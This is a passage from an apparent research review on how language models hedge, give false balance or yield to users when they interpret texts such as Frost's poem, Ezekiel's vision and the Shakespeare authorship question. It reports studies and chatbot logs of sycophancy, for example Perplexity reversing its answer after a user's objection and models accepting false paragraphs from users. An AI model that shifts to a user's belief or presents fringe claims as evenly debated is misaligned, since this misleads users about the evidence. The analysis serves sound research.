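The experiments on expressed doubt measured sentences like "I'm not sure", not reports of disagreement among experts. Researchers could compare the two by having raters and reward models score three versions of one short account of Frost's poem, one beginning "I'm not sure, but", one beginning "Scholars disagree, but", and one with neither opening. The experiment should also include the ghosts, about which critics do disagree, and Ezekiel's vision, which specialists agree does not describe aliens. If "scholars disagree" did not lower the score in any of these cases, training would do little to limit the phrase to texts where it is true.

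Using "interpretations vary" too widely could mislead readers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked on a task with a model that was sometimes wrong. Hedging only the wrong answers cut people's acceptance of them from 59 to 34 percent and hardly changed acceptance of correct answers. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, some correct answers were hedged too. People accepted 49 percent of these, compared with 87 percent without hedges, although the overall effect of this version was not statistically significant. Similarly, a model that hedges about Ezekiel as readily as about James could make readers doubt something specialists have settled.

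### Recorded hedges about Jesus and the Bible

The largest published collection of hedges related to a canonical text is the *AI Christian Benchmark*, released in September 2025 by The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian organization. It put seven common Google searches, including "Is the Bible reliable?", "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" and "What is the gospel?", to the free versions of seven AI platforms. Seven Christian scholars graded the answers by hand. None of the questions asked what a particular passage means, so the benchmark covers theology and history more than interpretation.

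Several answers were generic hedges. When asked about the Bible, the model listed as Llama 3.7 usually began by calling the book's reliability "a complex and debated topic among scholars". On the resurrection, it replied that belief largely depends on "faith and individual interpretation of religious texts". Neither sentence states a position or gives evidence.

Llama usually opens its answer to whether Jesus was a real person with a worse hedge: "The historicity of Jesus is a topic of ongoing debate among scholars and historians." GPT-4o's answer to a different question in the same benchmark correctly states that historians generally agree he existed and was crucified. Llama's hedge is misleading as well as vague because it suggests a serious dispute where there is very little.

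Graham, in the executive summary of *AI Christian Benchmark*, gives overall scores out of 100.

| Platform | Score | How the 2025 summary describes its answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 64 | Toward Christian faith |
| Perplexity | 64 | Toward Christian faith |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | "All sides" |
| GPT-4o | 59 | "All sides" |
| Grok 4 | 52 | Away from Christian faith |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | Away from Christian faith |
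| Llama 3.7 | 40 | Away from Christian faith |

The categories are not firm. Slides that the G20 Interfaith Forum later published list two platforms as leaning toward Christianity, two as leaning away and three as giving pluralist answers. The 2025 report compares Claude's answers to a less thorough version of the "all sides" approach, so a platform could easily be classed as either leaning away or pluralist.

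The scores measure agreement with the sponsor's theology. According to The Gospel Coalition, a score of 65 or above broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of Christian belief, and a score of 80 or above also reflects the organization's doctrinal documents and other Protestant creeds. A historian who gave an excellent account of the academic debate about the resurrection could score badly. Even the top platforms averaged just below 65, although the report describes their answers as broadly consistent with the creed.

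The graders also marked down some informative answers. When asked who Jesus is, GPT-4o explained Christian, Muslim, Jewish, historical and nonreligious views. In the report, this is an example of the "all sides" problem, because a reader would see Christianity as one option among many. But the answer explains what each group believes, so it isn't a generic hedge, and the question didn't specify a tradition. A low score on this benchmark can therefore mean either that an answer had little content or that it described several views in detail.

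Graham blames the differences between platforms on alignment, developers' work to make a model behave as they want. He argues that the platforms have similar technology and training text, and that no other theory explains such different answers. The full report also cites, as a sign of human interference, that some platforms opened most of their answers to a question with the same sentence.

The repeated openings could have appeared without anyone writing them. Response homogenization can produce nearly identical answers as a side effect of training, as Liu's ten matching replies about watermelon seeds showed. The platforms also differed in other ways. Perplexity searches the web and uses other companies' models, and the DeepSeek entry was apparently an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs rather than R1 itself. According to the later slides, 32 of 36 published types of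 alignment procedure involve human input or judgment, but that doesn't show how those people affected answers about Jesus. Alignment is a plausible explanation, particularly if a developer has written rules for contested topics, but the benchmark doesn't test it, because nobody compared a base model with its tuned version on these seven questions.

The organization reports that every platform can get full marks if the user asks for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed. The models evidently have the knowledge to give a detailed Christian answer but don't give one by default. This fits the evidence from LALA and from Du and colleagues that post-training often changes which knowledge a model uses without removing the rest.

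A second Christian benchmark uses language models to score answers. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 807 questions about subjects such as character, money and faith. The average score was about 17 points lower under Christian criteria than under general ones, and 31 points lower for faith and spirituality. The lead researchers work for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and developed the benchmark, so the company has an interest in the result.

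Skytland and colleagues say models default to "procedural secularism", which includes avoiding theological commitments and emphasizing personal choice. They attribute this to training that puts broad acceptability and safety first. This explanation resembles the Borda account, but the drop in scores can't confirm it, because the grading criteria became more specific while the questions stayed the same. Models could have scored lower because they answered questions about money or health without mentioning God.

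### Does preference tuning add hedges?

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries that models wrote before and after preference tuning. The models summarized documents that presented a claim as the finding of a large study, and some of the claims contradicted what the models treat as true. A summary counted as hedged if it weakened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "alleges".

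Tulu-3 70B hedged in 2.3 percent of its summaries of documents about safety and social topics after instruction tuning, and in 4.9 percent after DPO. Between those stages, the share of summaries that silently reversed the document's claim rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent, and silent reversal became the main failure. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that DPO doesn't make models hedge more, although hedging did become slightly more common while remaining rare.

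This is good evidence against the idea that preference tuning always pushes models toward caution. Its relevance to literature is limited, because the models' task was to report what a document said, not to interpret it. They also reported most claims faithfully on matters of opinion. An open question about a poem gives a model more freedom to avoid taking a side.

A task closer to interpretation did produce too many neutral answers. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) asked three tuned models to classify the position on abortion in 280 tweets. The dataset's labels marked 67.5 percent of the tweets as opposed to abortion. Zephyr labeled only 27.9 percent as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9 percent as opposed. All three used the neutral label too often, and none of the four prompts Kotte tried fully corrected this.

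The models had to recognize an opinion in a text, not offer one of their own. A model that misses the position in a tweet might also miss one in a poem. But understanding a tweet can require context that the model doesn't have, and developers may want models to be cautious about abortion. The study also didn't include the base models, so it can't show whether tuning was responsible.

In other recent tests, models rarely gave balanced answers. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, including abortion, the French Revolution and gravity, and repeated each prompt ten times. The share of answers that avoided taking a side ranged from 0 to 11 percent across topics, models and settings, and was usually zero. None of the topics was a canonical text.

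The prompts also told the models to answer "Yes or No" and explain briefly. A model that follows instructions will choose one, even if it would have hedged in an ordinary conversation. The results therefore show that a clear instruction can suppress most hedging, even on abortion, but not that models rarely hedge about open questions. Requiring models to pick a side would be a bad remedy for literature, because a model told "Are the ghosts real? Answer yes or no" would have to leave out a disagreement that a student needs to know about.

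### Telling a generic hedge from an informative answer

An answer that presents several readings is informative if it names them, cites evidence from the text for each, and explains how specialists regard them. These invented answers show how such an answer differs from a generic hedge.

| Text | Generic hedge | Informative plural answer |
|---|---|---|
| *The Turn of the Screw* | "James leaves the story open. Readers have debated the ghosts for over a century, and each person must decide." | "Critics haven't settled this. If the ghosts are real, we can understand how the governess describes Quint so exactly that the housekeeper recognizes him. If she imagines them, we can understand why the housekeeper sees nothing when the governess points to Miss Jessel." |
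| "The Road Not Taken" | "The poem is rich and ambiguous. Scholars have interpreted it in many ways." | "Most people know it as praise for going your own way, and the ending invites that. But the speaker has already said the roads were worn about the same, so specialists rarely accept it as simple praise. Many think he is making up a reason for his choice." |

A quick way to spot a generic hedge is to see whether it would still be true of a different book. "Scholars have interpreted it in many ways" is equally true of *Hamlet*, while the sentence about the housekeeper fits only one book. This check is imperfect because an answer can pass it by including a specific quotation that has nothing to do with the dispute.

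A reading's standing is the hardest part to judge because it differs from text to text. "Critics haven't settled this" is accurate for James's ghosts but would be misleading about whether Frost wrote a simple celebration of individualism. Calling the popular reading of Frost baseless, though, would overstate the case against it. Graders therefore need to know the scholarship, especially when one of the readings is fringe.

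ChatGPT's first reply to Alpaugh, that readers interpret Frost's poem in various ways, fails all three parts of this test. GPT-4o's answer about Jesus names the views clearly and gives some indication of their standing, but it cites no passages from the Bible or the Quran. A good answer about a text would cite them, though a user who only wanted a short introduction might not need them.

An informative plural answer might also do well with divided raters. Suppose we add one to the first example, and every rater ranks it just above the generic hedge. Its average win rate is about 0.73, compared with 0.52 for the popular reading, 0.40 for the generic hedge and 0.35 for the scholarly reading alone. The hedge had ranked first as a compromise, but it drops to third because every rater prefers the plural answer.

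Real raters may not prefer an informative answer that gives several readings. It takes longer to read, and raters who distrust the scholarly reading may also distrust an answer that explains it. But Bharadwaj and colleagues note that reward models often favor longer answers, which could help. Raters can't choose such an answer unless developers show them one.

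## False balance between fringe and consensus readings

An answer with false balance can look better informed than a generic hedge because it names the competing views and may describe each one accurately, but it misrepresents how much support they have. The hedge that Ezekiel's vision "means different things to different people" teaches a student almost nothing, but the claim that scholars are split between a throne-chariot and a spacecraft is false.

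The term "false balance" comes from research on news coverage of science. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined how leading American newspapers reported global warming. They argued that reporters' habit of giving both sides made a small group of doubters look about as credible as the scientific consensus. An article could quote everyone correctly and still misinform readers about the state of the science.

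The controlled experiments on language models that are relevant to false balance also concern science, trivia, politics or history. For fringe claims about texts, there is little evidence beyond chatbot conversations that people have published online, and many of those people advocate the claims.

### Two answers about Ezekiel

Both of these answers to question B are invented.

| Type of answer | Invented answer |
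|---|---|
| False balance | "There are two main theories about Ezekiel 1. Some experts think the prophet describes God arriving on a throne. Others, including Josef Blumrich of NASA, think he saw a spacecraft and described it as best he could. Both theories account for the wheels, and the debate continues." |
| In proportion | "Ezekiel describes God arriving on a throne-chariot. The text identifies the figure as the glory of the God of Israel, and winged creatures like these guarded sacred places across the ancient Near East. You may have heard that he saw a spaceship, an idea linked to the writer Erich von Däniken, but biblical scholars reject it. They are less sure how the double wheels fit together." |

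Most of the first answer is accurate, including its claims about Blumrich. But it misleads by calling the matter a debate and by counting Blumrich among the experts, since his knowledge of engineering gave him no special authority on Hebrew prophecy. The second answer also mentions the spaceship reading but includes scholars' view of it, and expresses uncertainty only about the wheels, which Ehrlich is also uncertain about.

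How much space the fringe reading deserves depends on the question. Someone who asks what the chapter means may not need to hear about spaceships at all, but someone who asks whether Ezekiel saw one needs a proper explanation of why scholars think he didn't. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) warn that a chatbot that bluntly shuts down questions about a conspiracy theory may do nearly as much harm as one that endorses it. They argue this partly on the grounds that corrections can entrench a belief, though later researchers have had trouble reproducing that effect. Even so, a curious reader of Ezekiel will probably learn more from the verse about the glory of God than from a refusal.

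### Due weight and the minority scholar

Wikipedia has a rule for this problem, called due weight. An article should present the significant views that appear in reliable published sources, in proportion to their prominence in those sources, regardless of how many people hold them. A general article may omit a view held by only a tiny minority, although that view can have an article of its own. Under this rule, an article on the Book of Ezekiel would give little or no space to von Däniken's spacecraft theory, while an article on von Däniken would describe it at length.

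A base model reproduces readings in the proportions found in its training text, where a hundred forum posts can outweigh one journal article. Giving each reading due weight would require someone to decide which sources are reliable and count only those.

The usual objection to such a rule is that it can exclude sound scholarship that few people agree with yet. In 2012, the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse described how he had studied the records of the 1886 Haymarket trial in Chicago and tried to correct Wikipedia's claim that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bombing. Other editors undid his changes and cited the rule on undue weight, because most published accounts disagreed with him. In literary criticism, a strict count of published opinion in the early 1930s would likewise have left little room for Edmund Wilson's argument about the governess in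 *The Turn of the Screw*.

This is a drawback, but an encyclopedia can accept it because its job is to report scholarship rather than to get ahead of it. A model's answer can reduce the drawback by labeling a minority reading as such and giving the best evidence for it. The model then has to distinguish minority scholars from fringe theorists. Counting their supporters won't do that, and how they respond to evidence is a better guide. Wilson modified his argument when another critic pressed him about the housekeeper's recognition of Quint. The spaceship theory does not explain the text's own identification of the figure or Ezekiel's later recognition of the creatures as cherubs.

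People also disagree about whose consensus should count. The Gospel Coalition recommends that chatbots answer questions about each religious tradition "from the consensus of its adherents" and invite discussion with other perspectives. This is a sensible way to explain what Christians mean by the gospel. It works less well for questions about what Ezekiel's creatures had in common with Babylonian art, because the people who have studied that may belong to any tradition or none.

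### When a user doubts settled science

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether a skeptical user can push a model into false balance. The July 2026 study used the tuned versions of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) and three topics on which scientists broadly agree: climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions concerned an established fact, such as the human role in warming since 1950. Others presented, as the user's own opinion, a common myth that the model should correct.

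Each question came with one of four signals from the user: neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical or strongly skeptical. The concerned version was a control, since a model that reacted to it as well would be responding to any sign of feeling and not to doubt in particular. With five wordings of each question and several ways of framing it, the experiment produced 135,000 responses. (The paper's own breakdown, three models by three topics by 22,500 conditions, would give 202,500, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

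A model judge first scored the answers from 0 to 3 for false balance and for faithfulness to the consensus. Nearly all scored close to the best possible mark at every level of doubt. Cheon therefore relied mainly on how often the answers used phrases that assert a consensus, hedge or present two sides.

On climate change, none of the models moved away from the consensus when answering a single message. Llama's rate of consensus phrases nearly tripled, from 0.066 with the neutral version to 0.185 with the strongly skeptical one, while its hedging and two-sided phrases hardly changed. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054, though the model's tone softened. Mistral's rose by 0.002, which is effectively no change. The concerned version had no effect on any of the models.

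Word counts could mislead here, since a model may write "scientists overwhelmingly agree" more often only because the user has raised the issue of agreement. A separate judge therefore compared pairs of Llama's answers to the same question and decided which asserted the consensus more strongly. The judge picked the answer to the skeptical user 63.6 percent of the time, which is clearly more than half but a much smaller effect than a threefold rise suggests.

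Cheon also used a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state whether the user had been neutral or strongly skeptical. It was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72 percent of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral held steady because it barely registered the doubt, and that such steadiness may not last. This is plausible, but the paper's margins of error imply only about 50 examples per model, and a test of whether these internal states cause the behavior was inconclusive.

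The results were less reassuring in longer conversations. Over five messages about climate change that became steadily more skeptical and ended in conspiracy theory, Llama's average assertiveness barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 while its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. Qwen became less assertive by 0.22 overall, and Mistral, which had been unaffected by a single skeptical message, became more assertive by 0.17.

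The topic also mattered. In single messages, strong skepticism raised Llama's score for correcting climate myths by 0.133 but lowered its score for correcting vaccine myths by 0.050. Qwen's factual answers changed by almost the same amount on both topics. A good result on one subject therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another, even for the same model, and Ezekiel differs from vaccines much more than climate does.

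These results make it less likely that tuned models adopt false balance at the first sign of doubt. That fits the yes-or-no test by Adas and colleagues, in which the few balanced answers were mainly about abortion and LGBT rights. But Cheon tested no base models, so the experiment can't show whether post-training made the models more or less steady. Larger models may also behave differently. And climate scientists have measured and publicized their consensus, which gives a model many stock phrases to repeat. Biblical scholars don't usually survey one another about whether the Bible describes spaceships, so a model defending their view would have to rely more on the text.

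### When the user believes the fringe reading

A user may go further than doubt and state a belief, such as "I think Ezekiel saw a spaceship." In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that respond to such statements. They used multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and engineering that the model could answer correctly. When they added "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong, the model sometimes changed its answer. For the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed the answer on 32.8 percent of these questions.

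The researchers focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Like Du and colleagues, they swapped parts of one run into another. They took a head's output from a run without the user's opinion and put it into a run with that opinion. A score of 1 meant the replacement fully restored the correct answer, and 0 meant it made no difference.

Two groups of heads stood out. Heads in earlier layers picked up the user's opinion, and heads in later layers retrieved an answer that the opinion had already biased. Mostly the same early heads were active when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. Switching off a few of them removed most of the agreement and reduced the model's accuracy only slightly.

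Chen and colleagues then compared the tuned Llama with its base model and found that both groups of heads existed before tuning. Post-training left the retrieval of answers nearly unchanged, with the ten strongest retrieval heads averaging an effect of 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the tuned one. It more than doubled the effect of the heads that carry the user's opinion. The ten strongest of these in the tuned model averaged 0.116, up from 0.051 in the base.

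This fits the finding by Du and colleagues that tuning largely preserves the way a model stores facts. It also suggests how a fringe reading could get into an answer. The model would still retain what it learned about cherubs and temple thrones, but the user's belief would influence the answer more.

The comparison has important limits. It covers one small model, whose post-training included more than instruction tuning, so it can't identify the stage responsible. To suit the base model, the researchers stated the wrong answer as a plain fact instead of a personal belief. The scores measure how much of the user's influence passes through particular heads, not how often the model gives in, so a base model could be equally easy to sway if the user's influence were spread over more heads.

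In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model could answer correctly and added a persuasive paragraph for a wrong answer. One such paragraph argued that Virginia was the first US state because Jamestown was founded in 1607. The false paragraph was presented either as a message from the user or as something the assistant had written earlier. The table gives the share of the test's TruthfulQA questions on which the model switched to the wrong answer.

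| Model | From the user, base (%) | From the user, tuned (%) | From the assistant, base (%) | From the assistant, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37.2 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7 | 59.1 | 41.6 | 57.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.7 | 57.0 | 36.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.6 | 41.5 | 38.3 | 48.7 |

Han and colleagues emphasize that tuning changed whose false paragraphs the models accepted most often. For all four base models it was the assistant's, and after tuning it was the user's for every model except Qwen. It is at least as striking that tuning made every model more likely to accept a false paragraph from the user, by 12 to 28 percentage points on these questions, and that the rates also rose on the other two sets. Three of the models also became more likely to accept a false paragraph from the assistant.

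Some of this increase may come from following instructions rather than from being easily misled, because the models were told to choose the correct answer "based on the document". A model that has learned to follow instructions will follow that one more reliably than a model that hasn't. When the researchers also told the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, the rate of accepting false answers on one set of questions fell by about 69 percent for GPT-4o and about 20 percent for GPT-4o mini. The rate hardly changed for the four open models, which is harder to explain as instruction-following.

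Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, gave four models arguments for or against political statements and found that their answers usually moved toward the side the argument supported. This isn't always a fault, since a good argument ought to have some effect on the answer to a debatable question. A student who notes that the housekeeper sees nothing when the governess points to Miss Jessel gives a model a reason to take the hallucination theory more seriously, while a student who says only "I believe the ghosts are imaginary" does not.

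Chen and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions, so a model could only keep the right answer or abandon it. In an open answer, a model can compromise, for example by explaining the throne-chariot and then adding that the user's spaceship theory is an equally valid reading of the chapter. Such a compromise would be the most likely way for a user's belief to produce false balance, and neither study could detect it.

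### Chatbots on who wrote Shakespeare

No published experiment appears to have compared base and tuned models on a fringe claim about a canonical text. The theory that someone else wrote Shakespeare's plays would be a good test case. Nearly all specialists accept that William Shakespeare of Stratford wrote them, sometimes with collaborators, while small groups of enthusiasts argue for Edward de Vere, the 17th Earl of Oxford, or for Christopher Marlowe.

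Some of those enthusiasts have published their conversations with chatbots. Woosnam's *I'm feeling better now, Dave* collects several for the Shakespeare Oxford Fellowship, which supports de Vere. Asked who wrote the plays, ChatGPT said most mainstream scholars favor the man from Stratford, but then cited "the strength of arguments on both sides" and called the question an "unresolved literary mystery". The answer states the consensus correctly, but it is still false balance because its conclusion treats that consensus as one side of an even contest. When the user suggested it should sign a declaration of doubt about Shakespeare's authorship, ChatGPT replied that it probably would if it were a person.

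Perplexity first answered that it would not sign. After Woosnam objected, it changed its answer to yes and thanked him for encouraging "a more nuanced examination". It later explained that its first answer had followed the conventional academic position. This looks much like the effect that Chen and colleagues studied, but Woosnam doesn't print his objection, so readers can't tell whether he offered evidence or only disagreed.

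In another conversation, Perplexity answered a neutral question by naming de Vere as the more likely author. But the web address suggests that the conversation had begun with a question about de Vere, and Perplexity said that it was relying on search results. The answer may therefore reflect the pages it found more than its training.

The wording of a question can also determine the answer. In an exchange on the Shakespeare Oxford Fellowship's site, a user asked a chatbot to make the case for Shakespeare without treating his name on the works as evidence, and the chatbot found no strong argument left. His name on the title pages is a large part of the evidence, so excluding it made this result likely.

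Other published replies vary. In *ChatGPT and Shakespeare Authorship* (2023), an anonymous blogger asked a plain question and was told that "there is no consensus on the answer" and, a few sentences later, that most scholars believe Shakespeare wrote the plays. Two posts on a different blog record contrasting replies. In *Ai is debunking the Oxford/Shakespere authorship (Theory)* (2024), ChatGPT gives the main obstacle to de Vere's claim, that he died in 1604 and scholars date *Macbeth*, *The Tempest* and *The Winter's Tale* later. In *2 totally opposite answers of 2 Ai (chatgpt. / google ai)* (2026), it calls the Marlowe theory the most logically coherent, while Google's AI, according to the blogger, took the opposite view. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, which may affect its replies to someone who often writes about the subject.

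These conversations show that chatbots can produce false balance about a canonical author, and worse. They don't show how often this happens, because enthusiasts are more likely to publish replies they find interesting. Most of the examples are single replies from unnamed versions of a product, and none has a base model for comparison.

Most academic research on language models and Shakespeare's authorship has not examined how models treat fringe theories. *T5 meets Tybalt* (2023) tested whether a language model could identify who wrote early modern plays from samples of the text. The model did poorly on most co-written plays, but it attributed the ones Shakespeare had co-written to him with high confidence, perhaps because its training text credited them to him alone. Scholars do argue about who wrote which scenes of these plays. The answer "scholars debate the authorship of some of the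 plays" is therefore accurate about collaboration but badly misleading if the user asked about de Vere.

Developers may have given little attention to theories of this kind. In November 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues asked six chatbots about nine political conspiracy theories, posing as a casually curious user. Safeguards varied widely between chatbots and theories. They seemed strongest where an answer might look racist, and on national traumas such as the September 11 attacks. A claim about de Vere involves neither, so a chatbot may have no special training to resist it.

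Models can also produce a fringe account because someone asks for one. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tested models on 500 contested historical events from 45 countries. With neutral prompts, 10.6 to 31.6 percent of answers were revisionist, mostly because they softened or left out damaging facts. With explicit instructions to be revisionist, 80.7 to 96.9 percent were. An essay in favor of de Vere isn't necessarily a failure if a user asked for it, but it is weak evidence of how the model would answer someone who just asked who wrote *Hamlet*.

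### The historicity of Jesus

The theory that Jesus never existed is also fringe. In The Gospel Coalition's benchmark, Llama's usual opening about an "ongoing debate" came close to false balance on the question of whether he was a real person. According to the Biblical Recorder, DeepSeek did best on this question and on whether Jesus rose from the dead, but struggled with who Jesus is.

The creeds that the graders used agree with historians that Jesus existed, so an answer that weighs the evidence properly should be consistent with both. The creeds and historians can differ on the resurrection, because a historian may describe what early Christians believed without affirming it. Whether Jesus existed would therefore be a good first question for an experiment. Researchers could ask it of the base and tuned versions of one model, with and without a sentence such as "I've read that Jesus never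 existed", and count how often the answer gives the two views equal weight.

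## Whether larger models read differently

Most of the experiments on users' doubts and beliefs used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Some open models have hundreds of billions. A model of that size might retain scholarship that a small one never learns, or it might only repeat the popular reading more fluently. Of the relevant studies, only LALA used questions about literature. The others used questions about facts, misconceptions and simple reasoning.

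### Two opposed expectations

A model can't memorize all its training text, and what it retains depends partly on how often something appears and partly on the model's capacity. The popular reading of "The Road Not Taken" appears so often that even a small model will probably learn it, while Samuel Johnson's note on the word "wretch" in *Othello* appears far less often. Extra capacity should therefore help models most in recalling rare scholarship.

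Lin and colleagues expected larger models to repeat popular errors more often. A larger model should learn its training text better, so it should make fewer mistakes such as wrong multiplications, but it should also pick up the text's misconceptions more accurately.

Both expectations can be right about the same model. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 90 of 100 passages on Frost's poem give the popular reading and 10 give the ironic one. Suppose also that ten of the 100 passages come from scholarly writing, and eight of those give the ironic reading. The other 90 come from speeches, posters and similar sources, and only two of those give the ironic reading. The table shows the best probability to assign to the popular reading for a model that can't tell the two settings apart and for one that can.

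| Model | After a scholarly opening | After an ordinary opening |
|---|---|---|
| Small, can't tell the settings apart | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Larger, can tell them apart | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The larger model's average penalty is about 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the small one (using natural logarithms), so training rewards it for learning the difference between scholarly writing and graduation speeches, and it gets better at imitating both.

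Post-training could then affect which of the two readings a user gets. If the example answers read like good criticism, tuning may move the larger model toward its scholarly setting. If raters prefer more inspirational answers, tuning may move it toward the popular one. The small model has no separate scholarly setting, so tuning would have to teach it the ironic reading directly. All the numbers in this example are invented, and nobody appears to have tested the idea on readings of a text.

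### The 2021 result and its reversal

In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful on TruthfulQA than smaller ones from the same family, a pattern they called inverse scaling. For example, they asked GPT-3 models of different sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer was "You smash a mirror." The second-largest model's answer was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest model's was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

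The first of those answers counts as true but is useless. The table separates such answers from informative ones for the four sizes of GPT-3. The last two columns come from subtracting the paper's figures.

| Parameters | True (%) | True and informative (%) | True but uninformative (%) | False and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 14.2 | 22.8 | 58.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 19.3 | 12.6 | 67.0 |
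| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 76.2 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 18.2 | 2.2 | 79.4 |

The largest model was less truthful than the smallest only because it gave fewer answers that were true but uninformative. It gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative, but also many more misconceptions. For a poem, this would mean fewer generic hedges, a few more corrections and much more repetition of the popular reading.

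Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't gain by writing something vague, so vague answers can't explain the whole decline. Larger models did better when the researchers changed a few words to remove the misconception, for example by asking where chocolate chip cookies, rather than fortune cookies, originated, so the questions weren't simply confusing. Filtering the questions against the largest GPT-3 exaggerated the decline somewhat. On the unfiltered questions, the average truth score (out of 1) fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, then rose to 0.28 for the largest.

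*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, notes that the pattern looked consistent across several other model families, but Gopher did not follow it. Lin and colleagues later added multiple-choice results for Gopher, InstructGPT and a model from Anthropic, and all three improved with size at the largest scales.

Anthropic's result is the most useful here because the company tested its model with and without context distillation, which trains a model to answer as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers always came first. Without that step, the same model got worse with size, as GPT-3 had. Here a form of post-training determined whether larger models did better or worse, much as the Frost example would predict, though the result concerns misconceptions, not poems.

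The trend can reverse without tuning, as it did with Gopher. Gopher's developers had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality scientific sources. The test conditions may have contributed too, because the developers gave Gopher a prompt describing a knowledgeable AI and showed it the answer options, while Lin and colleagues had scored each answer separately.

The improvement was slow at first. Lin and colleagues extended a straight line through three points and estimated that an InstructGPT with 10²⁰ parameters, more than 500 million times as many as the largest GPT-3, would still score only 48 percent, compared with 95 percent for a human. They expected faster progress in practice, and three points are too few for a reliable extrapolation.

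*Inverse Scaling* (2023) later classified TruthfulQA's result as "unwanted imitation", one of several reasons why a larger model may do worse at a task. Another is a "strong prior", in which a model has learned the usual meaning of something so well that it can't adjust when the meaning changes. In one experiment the paper discusses, researchers swapped two built-in Python functions, and larger models were worse at writing code that accounted for the swap. A strong prior could also cause a model reading an altered version of a famous passage to respond to the original it remembers and miss what has changed.

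### More right answers and more wrong ones

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who examined expressions of uncertainty.) The models included nine pairs of a base model and a tuned model of the same size, so the researchers could separate the effects of scale and tuning better than was possible with TruthfulQA's first results.

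The models answered questions on addition, anagrams, geography and science, and carried out practical tasks such as reformatting data. Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, a category that included refusals, hedges and text that didn't answer the question. Tuned models were correct more often than base models, but they avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers.

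This is possible because avoidance had made up so much of the total. Suppose a base model gets 20 questions in 100 right, 30 wrong and avoids 50, while its tuned version gets 50 right, 45 wrong and avoids 5. The tuned model is clearly more capable. But when it fails to give the right answer, it now gives a wrong one 90 percent of the time, up from 37.5 percent. (These numbers are invented, but the study found changes in the same direction.)

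Scale had a similar effect without tuning. Wrong answers became considerably more common as the base models scaled up, although right answers also became more common. The researchers measured scale by training compute, which depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so this isn't purely an effect of size.

A generic hedge about Frost would count as avoidant in this study. If the result carried over to literature, larger and more heavily tuned models would say "interpretations vary" less often and commit to a reading more often, whether or not it was right. But much of the base models' avoidance was text that wasn't recognizable as an answer, rather than caution.

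The geography questions offer some evidence about rare knowledge. Each asked for the most populous city within a certain distance of another city, such as within 98 kilometers of Altea, and the questions became harder as the named city became more obscure. All the models were less accurate on the harder questions. Across the five tests, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, where extra capacity should help if it goes to rarer material. However, OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size, its tuning also differed, and the geography questions require some reasoning about distance as well as knowledge. These results therefore don't show that a larger model remembers an obscure article on Frost.

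The study is also dated, since its newest models are from 2023 and it left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Its finding about users may be less dated. In a separate experiment, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could see were hard.

### What LALA found about size

LALA (2026) provides the most direct evidence. The table shows its top five models, as scored by specialists on the original questions and by GPT-5.6 Sol on reworded ones.

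| Model | Parameters | Specialists (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | not disclosed | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | not disclosed | 64.4 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not disclosed | 59.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 51.1 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Gemma scored two points higher than DeepSeek R1, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. This is a good argument against ranking models by size. The lead is small enough to be chance, though Sol's scores also put Gemma ahead. The parameter counts also exaggerate the difference in size, because DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

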